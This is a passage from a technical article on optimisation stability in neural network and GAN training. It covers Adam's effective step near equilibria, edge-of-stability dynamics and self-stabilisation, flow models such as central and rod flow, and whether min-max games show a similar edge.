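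Adam creates a different problem, because its effective step depends on past gradients. Mescheder and colleagues analyse a simple rule of this kind, in which the step is η/√(β + ε), where β is a running average of ‖F‖² and ε is a small constant. At an equilibrium β is zero, so the step becomes η/√ε. For η = 0.0002 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the step is 2, which is ten thousand times the nominal learning rate. An equilibrium that is stable at 0.0002 may well be unstable at 2. With mini-batches, the gradient estimates don't vanish at the equilibrium, so β stays above zero and the step stays below η/√ε. The step to use in the stability test therefore depends partly on the noise level.

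Adam also rescales each coordinate separately. At a differential Nash equilibrium of a min-max game, the flow stays stable under any fixed positive rescaling. The end points that Berard and colleagues found are not differential Nash equilibria, and at such points the optimiser's rescaling can determine whether the point is stable. In the earlier game f = −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2, for example, the flow converges only if the second player is faster than the first.

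There may also be no equilibrium to test. Mescheder and colleagues assume that one exists, but concede that it may not when the generator's output has the wrong dimension to match the data. Equilibria that do exist are often not isolated. In a network with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and set negative ones to zero, one can double the weights into a unit and halve those out of it without changing what the network computes. So if the loss depends only on the network's output, its fixed points come in continuous families. M has a zero eigenvalue along each family, which gives the borderline multiplier 1.

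Finally, M changes as the players move. A step that is within the limit early in training can exceed it later. A step that exceeds the limit at one position may also move the network to a position where it doesn't. Research on training with a single loss shows that this is common.

### The edge of stability

In ordinary minimisation, the limit on the step size η is 2 divided by the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues reported that when neural networks are trained with exact gradients and a constant step, the sharpness rises to about 2/η, where the step size is at its limit, and then hovers there. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss spikes but keeps falling on average.

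At that point the multiplier in the sharpest direction is close to −1, so the parameters jump from one side of a valley to the other at every step. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) describes these oscillations as linearly unstable yet bounded. The linear test correctly predicts that they grow. A change in the Hessian, which the test holds fixed, then stops the growth.

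Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, models this with three differential equations. Let w be the midpoint between two successive positions, u the direction of the jumps, x half their length, and S(w) the sharpness at w. Two of the equations are

dw/dt = −½(∇L(w + xu) + ∇L(w − xu))

dx/dt = (S(w) − 2/η)x

and the third turns u towards the sharpest direction. The second equation is the familiar limit, since jumps grow when the sharpness exceeds 2/η and shrink when it is lower. In the first equation, the average of the two gradients is ∇L(w) plus x²/2 times the gradient of the curvature along u. Large jumps therefore push the midpoint towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness until the jumps die down. The usual tendency towards sharper regions then takes over again. Damian and colleagues had named this feedback self-stabilisation in 2023.

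A loss with two parameters can show the effect. Take L = ½cx² + ½(c − 22)² with η = 0.1, so the curvature in x is c and the stability limit is 20. The loss has a local minimum at x = 0 and c = 22, which is too sharp for this step size. If x starts tiny, c first rises to about 22 while the jumps in x grow. The jumps then drive c down to about 18.7. After some further swings, gradient descent settles into a cycle with c = 20 and x alternating between 2 and −2. The loss stays above its minimum in this example, but a network has many other directions in which the loss can continue to fall.

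Marion tested the model on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, trained on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.02. The model reproduced both the spikes in the loss and the swings of the sharpness around 2/η = 100.

In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) compare two related models. Central flow follows the average position and keeps the sharpness at or below 2/η. Rod flow also tracks how the size of the jumps changes. Regis and Chewi extend both models to heavy-ball momentum and Adam, with a suitably rescaled sharpness. In their experiments on networks, the flows follow the discrete updates.

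In *Mirror Descent at the Edge of Stability*, Wang and Garg (2026) study a family of methods that measure distance differently at each point. One of these methods interpolates between gradient descent and the multiplicative weights rule. Sharpness measured with the matching distance hovered slightly above 2/η, while ordinary sharpness did not. They found that the usual explanation of self-stabilisation only partly carries over, because the changing distance adds a term.

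### Is there an edge of stability in games?

No study appears to have measured whether a game in training settles at its own stability limit. Such a study would have to track the multipliers of the update during GAN training and check whether the largest stays close to 1 in absolute value. The 2026 papers on the edge of stability concern a single loss. Regis and Chewi derive rod flow as gradient descent-ascent on a function taken from *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), which depends on two successive positions. The midpoint of the two positions descends on this function and the displacement between them ascends, but this min-max problem is a mathematical device for describing one learner. The nearest extension to actual games is the two-player principal flow in Rosca's thesis, *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, but it has no mechanism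 that would hold training near the limit.

There are two reasons to doubt that self-stabilisation carries over to games. First, it relies on jumps that reverse direction at every step, so that averaging two consecutive gradients cancels the jumps. When interaction is strong, the multipliers of a game leave the unit circle at a much smaller angle, so a full turn takes many updates. Second, the correction that remains after averaging over a turn is not in general the gradient of any function, so it need not point towards stability.

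The players' own updates can also remove the curvature that keeps them stable. Let f = ½ax² + xy, where the first player controls both x and a. With a held fixed, simultaneous GDA converges when η is below a. But the gradient of f with respect to a is x²/2, which is never negative, so any oscillation in x makes the first player reduce a. With η = 0.1 and a starting at 0.2, averaging over each cycle of the oscillation suggests that the players reach x = y = 0 only if they start within about 0.14 of it. If they start further away, a falls below 0.1 before the oscillation dies out, and the players then spiral outwards at an increasing rate.
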